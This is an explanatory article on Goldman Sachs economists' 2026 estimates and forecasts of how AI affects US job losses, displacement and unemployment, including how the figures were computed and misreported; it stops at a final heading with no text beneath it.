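# Goldman Sachs's 2026 warning that AI could raise US unemployment

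## What Goldman Sachs said in February 2026

Goldman Sachs, an American investment bank, employs economists who publish forecasts of growth, inflation and employment, mainly for investors. On 24 February 2026 one of them, Pierfrancesco Mei, released a note about the effect of artificial intelligence on jobs in the United States. Mei thought that AI had already led to some job losses in a few industries, and that it could raise unemployment a little before the end of the year.

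Goldman's economists estimated a net loss of 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month in 2025 in the industries most exposed to AI, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Companies cutting jobs as investments shift toward AI* (2026). Economists infer such losses from employment figures because they can't count them directly. *Goldman Sachs warns AI-fueled layoffs could raise the unemployment rate this year* (Sozzi, 2026), published by Yahoo Finance on the day of Goldman's note, reported that job growth had slowed where AI was most ready for use and had turned negative in a few subindustries.

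The unemployment rate stood at 4.3% when Mei wrote. Mei expected it to drift up to 4.5% by the end of 2026, partly because of AI, and then described a risk on top of that forecast. If companies adopted AI faster, the resulting job losses could add up to 0.3 percentage points more, which would make 4.8%. That is the upper end of a bad case, and 4.5% is the number to hold Goldman to. (The rate in fact fell, to 4.0% in November.)

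Mei's own words were mild. Job losses in the affected industries had been "visible but moderate", and AI could raise the unemployment rate "slightly".

### How the government counts jobs and unemployment

The note's two main figures are jobs lost and the unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that measures work and pay, publishes statistics on both every month but gets them from separate surveys.

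The unemployment rate comes from a survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask what each person aged 16 or over did during one week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. They ask about work and job search, not whether anyone is unemployed, and a computer program classifies the answers using fixed definitions, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. Anyone who did any paid work that week is employed. Answering a job advertisement counts as actively looking for work, but just reading advertisements doesn't. A person without a job is unemployed only if they actively looked for one in the previous four weeks and could have started, except that people on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back count even if they haven't looked.

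The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force. Everyone else is outside it, including most retired people, many students, and people who want a job but have stopped looking. The rate is then a simple fraction:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

The other survey goes to employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they have on their payrolls, and the total is called payroll employment. In January 2026 it was 158.63 million, up 130,000 from the month before, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Employment Situation* (2026), a summary prepared in Congress. This is a count of jobs, so a nurse who works for two hospitals appears twice. It leaves out farm workers and many of the self-employed, but it has detailed figures by industry, which makes it the natural place to look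 for jobs that AI has removed.

The surveys measure different things, so the number of jobs can fall while the unemployment rate stays the same. Suppose a town has a labour force of 1,000, of whom 957 have jobs and 43 are looking for work, and it then loses ten jobs.

| What happens | Employed | Unemployed | Labour force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 957 | 43 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
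| Employers lay off ten people, who all look for new jobs | 947 | 53 | 1,000 | 5.3% |
| Ten people retire and employers do not replace them | 947 | 43 | 990 | 4.3% |
| Ten people retire without replacement, and ten job seekers give up | 947 | 33 | 980 | 3.4% |

The town loses the same ten jobs in every row after the first. With layoffs, the unemployment rate rises by a full percentage point. With retirements, it rises only from 4.30% to 4.34%, so the rounded figure stays the same, and if some job seekers also give up, it falls.

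Something like the retirement case was happening across the whole country at the time. A week before the Goldman note, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr 2026), that job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over the past year. With few new jobs and few new people looking for them, unemployment was stable.

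### Net losses, exposure and displacement

A net job loss is the number of jobs removed minus the number added over the same period. An industry has a net loss of five if it lays off 100 people and hires 95, or if it lays off nobody but does not replace five people who quit. Goldman's figure of 5,000 to 10,000 a month is a net loss, so it may include vacancies that employers never opened, and it does not mean that AI put that many people out of work each month.

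Gross job gains and losses are far larger than the net change. Joseph Briggs, another Goldman economist, said in the bank's podcast episode *How Will AI Impact the Labor Market?*, recorded in mid-2026, that American employers create around 30 million jobs a year and destroy about 29 million.

Exposure is a score for how much of the work in an occupation or industry AI could do or assist. By itself, the score is little help in predicting whether anyone will lose a job. Displacement means that workers lose or leave their present job because of a technology, whether or not they find another. Briggs's team estimated in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) that AI could automate tasks that take up a quarter of all US work hours, but Briggs at the time expected it to displace only 6% to 7% of workers over about ten years.

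Displacement also differs from unemployment. Briggs describes displaced workers as people who have to find new jobs, and expects the economy to reabsorb them eventually. Someone who loses a call centre job on Friday and starts at a clinic on Monday has been displaced but is never counted as unemployed. Mei's claim that displacement could raise unemployment "slightly" therefore depended on how many workers would be displaced and how long they would spend looking for work.

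### How large the figures are

AI's toll of 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month looks serious compared with recent job growth. The US economy added only 181,000 jobs in all of 2025, about 15,000 a month, according to KSL's *The US economy added a stronger-than-expected 130,000 jobs last month* (2026), so the toll equals a third to two thirds of the average monthly gain. But it is less than half of one per cent of the jobs that employers destroy, which number 29 million a year, or about 2.4 million a month.

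The first comparison correctly sets one net figure against another, but it makes the AI figure look more important than it is. In a year as weak as 2025, the net gain is a small difference between the very large numbers of jobs gained and lost, so almost any effect looks big beside it. Two weeks before Mei's note, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its total for 2025 from 584,000 new jobs to 181,000. That revision of about 400,000 is more than three times 120,000, the top of Goldman's range for the AI effect that year.

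It is also worth converting the jobs into points of unemployment. Briggs has equated 9% of workers with 15 million people, which implies a workforce of about 167 million. On that basis:

- Goldman's estimate for 2025 comes to between 60,000 and 120,000 jobs over twelve months. If every one of them had left somebody unemployed, the rate would have risen by 0.04 to 0.07 points.
- The rise that Mei forecast for 2026, 0.2 points, means about 330,000 more unemployed people.
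- The additional risk from faster adoption, 0.3 points, means another 500,000.

Another year of losses like those of 2025 would therefore not have brought the rate close to 4.5%. To reach that level, AI would have had to cause larger losses, or other factors would have had to weaken the labour market as well. Both were consistent with the forecast, since AI was only part of the reason for the expected rise, according to Sozzi's summary.

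All of this would have been hard to see in the headline statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in payroll employment as statistically significant only if it is about 136,000 jobs or more. The household survey's estimate of the number of unemployed people has a 90% chance of being within about 300,000 of what a full census would find. That margin is almost 0.2 percentage points of the unemployment rate, nearly the whole rise that Mei predicted. A single month's rate would therefore have been weak evidence for Mei's prediction (at 4.5%) or against it (at 4.3%).

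Goldman's other publications that spring were also consistent with a small effect in a few industries and occupations. Fortune (2026) reported that in early March, a week after the note, the bank's analysts called the correlation between AI adoption and broad labour market outcomes small and statistically insignificant. On 18 March Briggs pointed to tech, whose share of total employment had dropped below its long-term trend, and to management consultants, call centre workers and graphic designers. No significant change due to AI had yet appeared in the national mix of jobs.

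### How the press reported it

On the Sunday before the note came out, the analyst group Citrini Research published a hypothetical scenario in which AI doubles unemployment by 2028. The next day, IBM's shares fell 13.5% after the AI company Anthropic wrote that its technology could help modernise the old COBOL programs still running in banks and government. Sozzi covered the Goldman note together with these two stories, and many readers understandably took it as another alarming story about AI.

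Sozzi's article quoted Mei accurately and at some length, but its headline referred to "AI-fueled layoffs", which is narrower than Mei's subject because a net loss can also come from reduced hiring. Other outlets were less accurate. Allwork.Space ran a Reuters text saying that accelerating *adoption* of AI could push unemployment higher, but its headline, *AI-Driven Job Losses Accelerate* (2026), meant that the job losses themselves were already accelerating. Fine Day Radio's *Major Companies Slash Thousands of Jobs as AI Technology Takes Over* said that AI "could significantly increase unemployment", where Mei had written "slightly". The station also dropped the word "net", presenting the figure of 5,000 to 10,000 a month as a count of eliminated jobs.

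On 25 February Reuters mistakenly attributed to Goldman's economists the finding that AI was responsible for 7% of all planned layoffs in January. Two days later a corrected version of the article credited the figure to a survey by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the job cuts that companies announce. CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026) had attributed the 7% to Challenger earlier in the month, before Mei's note existed. But copies of the first Reuters version stayed online, and Fine Day Radio repeated the 7% without mentioning Challenger.

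According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), US-based employers announced 108,435 job cuts in January and gave AI as the reason for 7,624 of them. The latter number falls within Goldman's range of 5,000 to 10,000, but the two figures measure different things. Challenger adds up the cuts that employers in every industry say they plan to make, accepts the employers' stated reasons, and doesn't subtract new hiring. Goldman's figure is an economist's estimate of the net change in jobs in a handful of industries during the previous year.

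The 7% figure is also weak evidence. It covers only one month, and Econbrowser's *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026) put the share for all of 2025 at 4.5%. Adding every cut that employers attributed to a "technological update" would raise that only to 6.2%. The chemical maker Dow announced about 4,500 cuts in January and cited AI and automation, so it alone may account for much of the month's total. Employers also have reasons to name AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said it was difficult to tell how much AI was affecting layoffs and that the stock market seemed to reward companies that mentioned it. Challenger attributed Amazon's 16,000 cuts that month mainly to earlier over-hiring and surplus layers of management, but Reuters included Amazon in its list of layoffs linked to AI.

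### Who speaks for Goldman

Two groups of economists at Goldman Sachs write about AI and jobs and publish separate estimates, but headlines tend to attribute both groups' forecasts simply to "Goldman Sachs".

Mei works on the US team under David Mericle, the bank's chief US economist. Mericle and Mei were worried about the labour market before AI became the main story. In October 2025 they wrote about "jobless growth", in which output rises while companies neither hire nor fire many people (Fortune, 2025). Elsie Peng, also on the US team, published a new estimate in April 2026 that put the net loss from AI at about 16,000 jobs a month. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt* gives one component of that estimate, a gain of about 9,000 jobs a month in occupations where AI makes workers more productive but employers still need them.

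Briggs co-leads the global team, and Sarah Dong works on AI with him. They focus mainly on the long run. In January 2026 they published *How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?*, and AEI's *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) described them as taking the fear seriously but largely rejecting it. Mei's note drew on both teams. Mei presented the 4.5% forecast as the baseline and credited the extra 0.3 points to "our global economics team".

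By the middle of the year Briggs was also giving a monthly figure, a drag of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs across tech, management consulting, graphic design and similar fields. The estimates of 5,000 to 10,000 in February, 16,000 in April and 10,000 to 15,000 in the summer are poor evidence of a trend, because they come from different economists who did not all cover the same jobs or the same months. Dong does claim a change over time in the latest analysis, writing that AI's effect on the labour market had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

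## Goldman's estimate of the jobs already lost to AI

Goldman's economists estimate the jobs lost to AI as the gap between how many people work in an industry or occupation and how many would have worked there without AI. Official statistics record the first number, but economists have to estimate the second.

### Measuring a shortfall

In its simplest form the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the industries or occupations where AI could already do much of the work.
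2. Work out how employment there would have changed without AI, usually by extending the trend of earlier years.
3. Subtract actual employment from that trend.
4. Add up the shortfalls and divide by the number of months.

A hypothetical industry with 500,000 workers that grew by 2% a year before AI arrived would have 510,000 a year later if that trend continued. If it has only 498,000, the shortfall is 12,000, or 1,000 a month, even though employment fell by just 2,000.

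The answer depends heavily on the second step. If the industry's normal growth was 1%, the trend gives 505,000 jobs and the shortfall drops to 7,000. If the industry was already shrinking by 1% a year, the trend gives 495,000, and AI would appear to have added 3,000 jobs. Tech companies hired unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, so a trend drawn through those years would be too steep and exaggerate the later loss. Goldman's June 2026 report on pay used 2015 to 2019 as the normal period, according to Bu in *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This keeps the pandemic out of the baseline.

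PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* reported on an August 2026 study in which Goldman put employment in US call centres 39% below trend. But companies have been moving call centres abroad, and customers online, for decades. The gap between actual employment and the trend includes the effects of everything that changed after the trend period, and attributing it to AI is the economist's interpretation.

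### What is public about the February method

Mei's estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 jobs lost a month is based on subindustries chosen by how ready AI was for use in each, according to Sozzi. The rest of the method is not public. Goldman has not released the list of subindustries, the score that put one on the list, the trend for each, or the reason the top of the range is double the bottom.

Mei probably used a list of industries similar to one Goldman Sachs published in August 2025. That work, by Briggs and Dong, named marketing consulting, graphic design, office administration and call centres as industries where employment had already fallen below trend. Nobody outside the bank and its clients can rerun the calculation with a flatter trend, and the width of the range suggests that the assumptions mattered a good deal.

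Goldman had produced a similar figure before. In autumn 2025, its economists tried to explain why US job growth had slowed by 100,000 a month. They attributed most of the slowdown to immigration restrictions, federal workforce cuts and uncertainty over tariffs, and only 10,000 a month to AI, according to AllMind's *Why Employers Aren't Hiring Anymore*. Even at the top of Mei's range, then, AI was a minor cause of the weak job market of 2025.

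### Elsie Peng's estimate of April 2026

Goldman disclosed much more about the estimate Peng published in April. Peng started from occupations instead of industries and gave each occupation two scores.

One measure is a displacement score, which Goldman had used in earlier work. The other, a complementarity index developed by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), measures how far AI can take over some of a worker's tasks while the job still requires human judgment, creativity and dealing with people. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) illustrates the difference with two occupations exposed to AI. Companies can largely automate the work of customer service representatives. Interior designers have less structured tasks and often have to be on site, so AI is more likely to assist than replace them.

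With both scores, Peng could separate substitution, where AI does work that a person was paid to do, from augmentation, where AI makes a worker more productive but the employer still needs the worker. An ordinary exposure score mixes the two. Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors had the highest risk of substitution, while judges, education workers and construction managers had the most potential for augmentation.

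Peng then related these scores to federal employment data for each occupation. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in the Fortune article *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* that the results are inferred from a regression, not counted directly. The regression finds the line that best fits the relation between an occupation's score and its employment growth. The slope of the line is the growth lost for each extra point of exposure. Multiplying that loss by each occupation's score and size, then adding the results, gives an estimate of the number of jobs lost.

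Goldman's August 2026 study covered more than 800 occupations. In the US data, 10% AI exposure was associated with annual headcount growth that was 0.1 percentage points slower, according to City AM's *Goldman: Junior white-collar workers squeezed hardest by AI hiring slump*. If that relation holds at higher levels of exposure, an occupation with a million workers and 50% exposure would have 5,000 fewer jobs after a year than it would have had without AI.

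Peng's results for the year before April 2026 were:

| Effect | Jobs per month | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | −25,000 | +0.16 points |
| Augmentation | +9,000 | −0.06 points |
| Net | −16,000 | +0.1 points |

The losses fell mainly on younger and less experienced workers.

Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, also sorted jobs by AI exposure and found that AI had added at most 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. The agreement is some evidence that Peng made no gross error, but it is not strong confirmation, because two banks that apply similar methods to the same economy will tend to make the same mistakes.

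I would trust the gain of 9,000 least.

The occupations with high augmentation scores include physicians and education workers, but hospitals and schools also hire for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population or a bigger public budget. Unless the regression fully controls for those influences, some of that hiring will look like a benefit of AI.

### How augmentation can add jobs

A tool that lets each worker do more could lead employers to hire more workers. Peng explains that higher productivity reduces the number of workers needed for a fixed amount of output, but also makes each unit cheaper, so customers may buy more.

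Suppose that 100 interior designers complete 1,000 projects a year, and AI raises the output of each by 25%. The same 1,000 projects now take only 80 designers. The labour cost of a project falls by 20%, and suppose that the price falls by as much. What happens to employment depends on how customers respond:

| Projects ordered at the lower price | Designers needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 |
| 1,100 | 88 |
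| 1,250 | 100 |
| 1,500 | 120 |

Economists describe the customers' response with the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If productivity rises by a factor A and the price falls in proportion, then

new employment ÷ old employment = A^(ε − 1)

Employment grows if ε is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. In the example, ε is about 1.8 if orders rise to 1,500 projects and about 0.4 if they rise to 1,100. If the studio keeps the savings as profit instead of cutting its prices, orders stay at 1,000 and 20 designers lose their jobs.

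Goldman Sachs calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using coal more efficiently increased total consumption. Efficiency made coal effectively cheaper, so more industries adopted it.

Radiology is a more recent case. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists adopted AI widely, and both their number and their pay have since risen, according to the Morgan Stanley report cited by Axios. This is good evidence that high exposure to AI doesn't have to destroy an occupation, but weaker evidence that AI created the extra jobs, since demand for scans could have grown anyway.

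More jobs do not always mean higher pay. On Goldman Sachs' podcast, Neil Thompson of MIT argued that the effect on jobs and pay depends on which part of a job a machine takes over. Satellite navigation replaced the most expert part of taxi driving, knowing the routes. Many more people could then do the work, so the number of drivers rose and their pay fell. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, leaving fewer but better-paid proofreaders. Peng's figures count only jobs, so they do not distinguish gains like those in taxi driving from gains like those in radiology.

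### The estimates of summer 2026

On 29 May, Dong and Briggs estimated the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in Goldman's regularly updated AI Adoption Tracker. In *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, Lichtenberg (2026) described this as an improvement on Peng's figure of 16,000 and attributed the improvement to the construction of AI data centres.

That explanation is probably wrong. According to Bu, the 11,000 is the net monthly fall in employment in industries where companies have already established uses for AI. Lichtenberg's own examples are marketing, graphic design, customer service, document processing and software. Construction is not among them, so hiring more builders would not change the figure. The simpler explanation is that Peng's estimate covers exposed occupations throughout the economy, while Dong and Briggs looked at a limited group of industries.

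Dong and Briggs estimated that data-centre construction was adding roughly 9,000 jobs a month, and Peng's estimate of the gain from augmentation was also about 9,000. The figures match by coincidence and measure different things, so subtracting the construction jobs from 25,000 to get 16,000 would be a mistake.

Briggs gave his range of 10,000 to 15,000 a month on the podcast, which Metacast's *How Will AI Affect Jobs?* (2026) dates to 2 July. The 11,000 falls inside this range, and the industries overlap, so Briggs was probably giving a rounded version of the same estimate. However, Briggs spoke of a drag, which is a shortfall from the growth that would otherwise have happened, whereas Bu writes of employment falling, so it is unclear whether the two figures measure the same thing. In an industry that used to grow, a fall of 11,000 would mean a shortfall of more than 11,000.

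These estimates shouldn't be combined into one series with each other or with Mei's, because their methods cover different jobs. Peng's method includes a hospital's bill collector, for example, because bill collecting is an exposed occupation. A method that starts from exposed industries leaves that job out, because hospitals aren't in an exposed industry. But it includes a receptionist at a graphic design firm, regardless of how exposed the receptionist's own job is.

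The dates also make a difference in method a far more likely explanation for the gap between Mei's figure and Peng's than a sudden jump in losses. Mei's estimate covers 2025, and Peng's covers roughly the year to March 2026, so they share nine months. If both measured the same thing, and losses ran at 10,000 a month throughout 2025, the top of Mei's range, those nine months would account for 90,000 of Peng's 192,000. The other 102,000 would have to come in the first three months of 2026, at 34,000 a month. The rate would then have to drop by about two thirds by the summer.

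### From jobs to points of unemployment

To compare a monthly job loss with the unemployment rate, multiply it by twelve and divide by the labour force, which is close to 170 million people. For Peng's estimate:

16,000 × 12 = 192,000

192,000 ÷ 170,000,000 = 0.11%

The same calculation for the other estimates gives:

| Estimate | What it covers | Jobs per month | Jobs per year | Share of labour force |
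|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei, February 2026 | Most exposed industries in 2025 | 5,000–10,000 | 60,000–120,000 | 0.04–0.07% |
| Peng, April 2026 | Exposed occupations, after gains from augmentation | 16,000 | 192,000 | 0.11% |
| Dong and Briggs, May 2026 | Industries with established uses of AI | 11,000 | 132,000 | 0.08% |
| Briggs, July 2026 | Tech, management consulting, graphic design and similar | 10,000–15,000 | 120,000–180,000 | 0.07–0.11% |

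The last column is the rise in the unemployment rate, in percentage points, if every lost job leaves one more person looking for work. Peng's published figures are close to those in the column. A loss of 25,000 jobs a month would add 0.18 points on this assumption, and Peng reports 0.16.

The assumption is pessimistic, because a lost job need not leave anyone unemployed. Peng and another Goldman economist, Walker, made a similar point in a May note quoted by the Miami Herald. They wrote that AI had arrived during "a labor shortage in the most AI-exposed occupations". Employers struggling to fill jobs could stop advertising some of them without laying anyone off. The 0.1 points is therefore close to the most that losing 192,000 jobs could directly add to the unemployment rate, and the real effect may well have been smaller.

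American employers end 29 million jobs each year, and Peng's net loss equals roughly one in every 150 of them. The 300,000 a year that Peng attributes to substitution, before counting any gains, is still only about 1%. So someone who loses a job in the United States is very unlikely to have lost it to AI, though AI is clearly a more likely cause for a claims clerk than for a nurse.

### What the estimates leave out

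Peng expected the true effect on total employment to be smaller than 16,000 jobs a month, because the method does not fully capture some of the jobs that AI creates. Some of these jobs come from the extra demand that higher productivity creates. For example, if AI makes insurance cheaper, households have more money left for restaurants and home repairs, so those businesses hire more workers.

A comparison between occupations is bad at distinguishing jobs that AI destroyed from jobs that it moved to other occupations. Suppose employment grows by 1% in exposed occupations and by 2% in all others. The regression finds a one-point gap, which is consistent with either explanation. If both groups would have grown by 2% without AI, then AI destroyed jobs. If both would have grown by 1.5%, then AI moved jobs from one group to the other, with no net loss if the groups are the same size.

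Workers who change occupation cause a related problem. When a bill collector retrains as a care assistant, the exposed group loses a worker and the other group gains one. The gap between the groups widens by two, although total employment is unchanged.

The estimate also leaves out some losses. An industry estimate based on payroll employment will miss freelancers, such as an illustrator whose clients have switched to an image generator. Graphic design, which appears in nearly all of Goldman's lists, has many freelancers. A count of jobs also leaves out shorter hours or lower pay for people who keep their jobs. Goldman has not estimated these losses, and it is hard to say how much of the omitted job creation they would offset.

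### Data-centre construction

The largest measured omission from Goldman's estimate is data centre construction, which employs electricians, heating and cooling specialists, and builders of commercial premises and power lines. In the May 2026 tracker, Dong and Briggs put the gain at 212,000 jobs since 2022. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the gain had reached 319,000 by the 1 December edition.

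The 319,000 figure is also a gap between actual employment and a trend. It measures how far employment in the kinds of construction that data centres use has outpaced construction employment in general. Some of these electricians would otherwise have been wiring offices or houses, so data centres may have brought fewer than 319,000 people into work. Lichtenberg's headline put the figure beside Goldman's count of layoffs that companies blamed on AI, but one can't be subtracted from the other, because the first is an estimated excess over a trend and the second is a tally of announcements.

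The estimate rose by 107,000 jobs between the two editions, or nearly 18,000 a month over about six months. That is twice the rate that Dong and Briggs gave in May, though part of the increase may come from revised data or a revised trend. If the figures are right, data-centre construction was adding slightly more jobs each month in the second half of 2026 than Peng thought AI had been removing a year earlier. AI's total effect on the number of American jobs would then have been close to zero, or even positive, while call centres and design firms were still shrinking.

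The new jobs mostly went to different people from those who lost work. A laid-off customer service worker cannot start as an electrician the next week, and may not live near a building site. An extra construction job offsets a lost office job in the unemployment rate only if someone without work can take it.

These construction jobs also end when the building work is finished. A completed data centre needs only a small staff of technicians, cooling engineers and guards. Lichtenberg reported that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group backed by the technology industry, expects the boom to create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent jobs in operations. These totals look generous beside Goldman's 319,000 and must include a much broader range of jobs. The ratio of nearly seven temporary jobs to each permanent one is more informative.

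Construction can keep offsetting new job losses elsewhere only if it keeps expanding. If companies build as much in 2027 as in 2026, the 319,000 workers keep their jobs, but construction stops adding new ones. If companies build less, some of those workers lose their jobs. Goldman's estimates for marketing, design and customer service would not include those losses, even though spending on AI had created the jobs.

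## Goldman's forecast of displacement and unemployment

Goldman calculates its long-run forecast separately from its estimates of jobs already lost. Briggs and Dong start with how much they expect AI to raise productivity, then use the record of earlier technologies to estimate how many people that increase would put out of work.

The calculation uses a 15% productivity gain, an adoption period of about ten years and the historical relationship between productivity growth and unemployment. According to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), each percentage point of technology-driven productivity growth typically raises the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points, and the effect disappears after two years.

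### From productivity to unemployment

The 15% is a one-time rise in output per hour worked. Productivity grows faster than usual while businesses adopt AI, then returns to its normal pace. If the gain arrives evenly over ten years, the sum is short:

15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year

1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 points on the unemployment rate

Adoption in five years would double the yearly gain to 3 points and the rise in unemployment to 0.9 points. This arithmetic is an illustration, not Goldman's model, but it comes close to the bank's published figures of half a point in August 2025 and 0.6 points in January 2026.

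Goldman forecasts a rise in unemployment of only about half a point because it expects most people who lose jobs in one year to find others before the next group loses theirs. If each point of productivity growth permanently added 0.3 points to unemployment, a 15-point gain would add 4.5 points. The table, also an illustration, shows the highest rise in unemployment under different assumptions.

| | Each year's effect lasts one year | Each year's effect lasts two full years | The effect never fades |
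|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption over ten years | 0.45 points | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Adoption over five years | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 4.5 points |

An effect that fades to zero over two years falls between the first two columns. That fits Briggs's statement on Goldman Sachs' podcast that the rise would stay below one percentage point in any given year.

The 15% productivity gain is itself a forecast, and businesses expect much less in the near future. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, whereas steady progress toward 15% would bring 4.5% in that time. New technologies often spread slowly at first, so the survey doesn't rule out Goldman's total. But if the executives are right,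 Goldman's rule implies that AI will add only about 0.14 percentage points to unemployment during those years.

### How many workers AI would displace

Goldman's displacement figures are much larger than its unemployment figures because they include workers who find new jobs immediately. The displacement figures have also grown over time.

Goldman estimated in 2023 that AI could replace about 7% of jobs, according to the think tank American Action Forum. In August 2025, Briggs and Dong put displacement at 6% to 7% of workers, or roughly 11 million jobs according to Fortune. Their estimates ranged from 3% to 14% under other assumptions. By June 2026, Briggs's estimate was about 9%, or 15 million people over ten years.

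Briggs still forecast a 15% productivity gain from AI, but the method for counting the people affected had changed. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), the earlier method counted the "stock" of unemployed workers, while the new one counts the "flow" of workers out of their jobs.

Suppose an insurer replaces 100 claims clerks with software. Forty find new jobs within a couple of weeks, ten retire, and fifty look for work for several months. An economist counting departures would include all 100, but the effect on the unemployment rate would be only about fifty people.

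Under the new method, each 1% of technology-driven productivity raises the rate at which jobs disappear by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over the following two years. For the full uplift:

15 × 0.5 = 7.5% of workers

15 × 0.6 = 9% of workers

So 9% is the top of the range. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* gave the rule as "about half a percentage point" and attributed the 15 million figure to it, but half a point gives 7.5%, or about 12.5 million people. In October 2026 Briggs wrote that "up to" 9% of workers could lose or leave their jobs, which fits the calculation better than PYMNTS's "over 9%".

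It is less clear how Goldman arrived at 6% to 7%. The unemployment rule alone would give 4.5%. Goldman's August 2025 summary connects the estimate with a study that scored more than 800 occupations on factors such as how repetitive their tasks are and how serious AI's errors would be. By January, Briggs and Dong were attributing it to the historical relationship between productivity gains and job loss, in a passage quoted in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (Edwards, 2026). Perhaps both methods gave similar answers.

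Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs had "been raising this number for a while". Lichtenberg also noted that Briggs spoke in June of workers being "reallocated to new positions", whereas the October note called them displaced. But Briggs used both "displaced" and "reallocated" in the June interview, so the tone changed less than the comparison suggests. PYMNTS's headline, that AI will "eliminate" 15 million jobs, is further from what Briggs said, because the forecast also includes new jobs for displaced workers.

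#### The October 2026 checks

*5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, Zhao's article on Wallstreetcn, describes several tests of the historical rule in Briggs's October note. Across the economy, a 1% productivity gain from technology raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at the effect's peak, and the effect again faded in about two years. Industry-level data gave the same range. With 0.4 instead of 0.3, the simple calculation for ten-year adoption gives exactly 0.6 points.

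Hiring also fell, by about 0.2 points for each 1% gain in productivity. Over the whole productivity uplift, that adds up to 3%, which Goldman lists as a drag on employment on top of the 9%. Together, the effects on job loss and hiring come to 0.7 to 0.8 points, about twice the rise in unemployment. This is rough because it compares a running total with a peak, but it suggests that around half of the disruption doesn't show up in the unemployment rate.

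Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected to cut employment by 0.7% while productivity rose by 1.4%. This implies a loss of half a point of jobs for each point of productivity, which is close to Goldman's ratio. The executives' figure is a net change at their own firms, so it isn't a direct test of Goldman's rule. Employees in the same project, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

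Briggs also looked at 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard, including typists, travel agents, bank tellers and meter readers. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years. Employment of photo processors fell by nearly 60% after digital cameras arrived. The declines came mainly from more workers leaving. The annual rate of departures rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while hiring rates fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points.

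Goldman rightly treats the 25% as close to an upper limit. It chose these occupations because technology had reduced the need for them, so they provide little evidence about occupations that AI could affect but hasn't yet. The comparison with the past seems fair at least for telephone operators and bill collectors, two of the chosen occupations that Peng also rated among the most at risk from AI.

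### The January scenarios and February's extra 0.3 points

In January 2026 Briggs and Dong published what would happen to unemployment if their main assumptions were wrong. AEI reported three cases:

| Scenario | Peak rise in the unemployment rate | Additional unemployed people |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption over about ten years | 0.6 points | 1 million |
| Faster adoption, or AI that displaces more workers than past technologies did | About 1.2 points | About 2 million |
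| Both together | About 2.4 points | 4 million |

The figures double at each step because the assumptions are multiplied together. In the simple version of the calculation, the rise in unemployment is annual productivity growth times the unemployment that each point of growth causes. Doubling either number doubles the rise, and doubling both quadruples it.

A rise of 2.4 points is four times the base case, but Goldman expected unemployment to come back down even in that scenario. Briggs and Dong called the base figure a "gross" increase, presumably because it doesn't account for the jobs that AI creates.

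A month later, Mei, citing Briggs and Dong's team, added 0.3 points for faster adoption. Goldman hasn't published the calculation behind that figure, but by the historical rule, 0.3 points of unemployment corresponds to one more point of productivity growth in a year. If so, AI would raise productivity by 2.5% a year instead of 1.5% and deliver the whole 15% in six years.

On this reading, February's warning was about the first year of January's faster scenario. The gap between 0.6 and 1.2 points is the extra unemployment at the peak, and Mei allowed for half of it by December. This is a reconstruction, but it agrees with Briggs's account in March, in which the risk was that AI would displace the same workers sooner. Goldman Sachs quoted Briggs as saying that the economy could do worse than forecast if "some job losses pulled forward", and that the Federal Reserve might respond by cutting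 interest rates.

Mei's figure was much smaller than the 9% circulating by the summer because it referred to extra unemployment at the end of one year, while the 9% referred to displacement over a decade.

### Why Goldman expects the rise to be temporary

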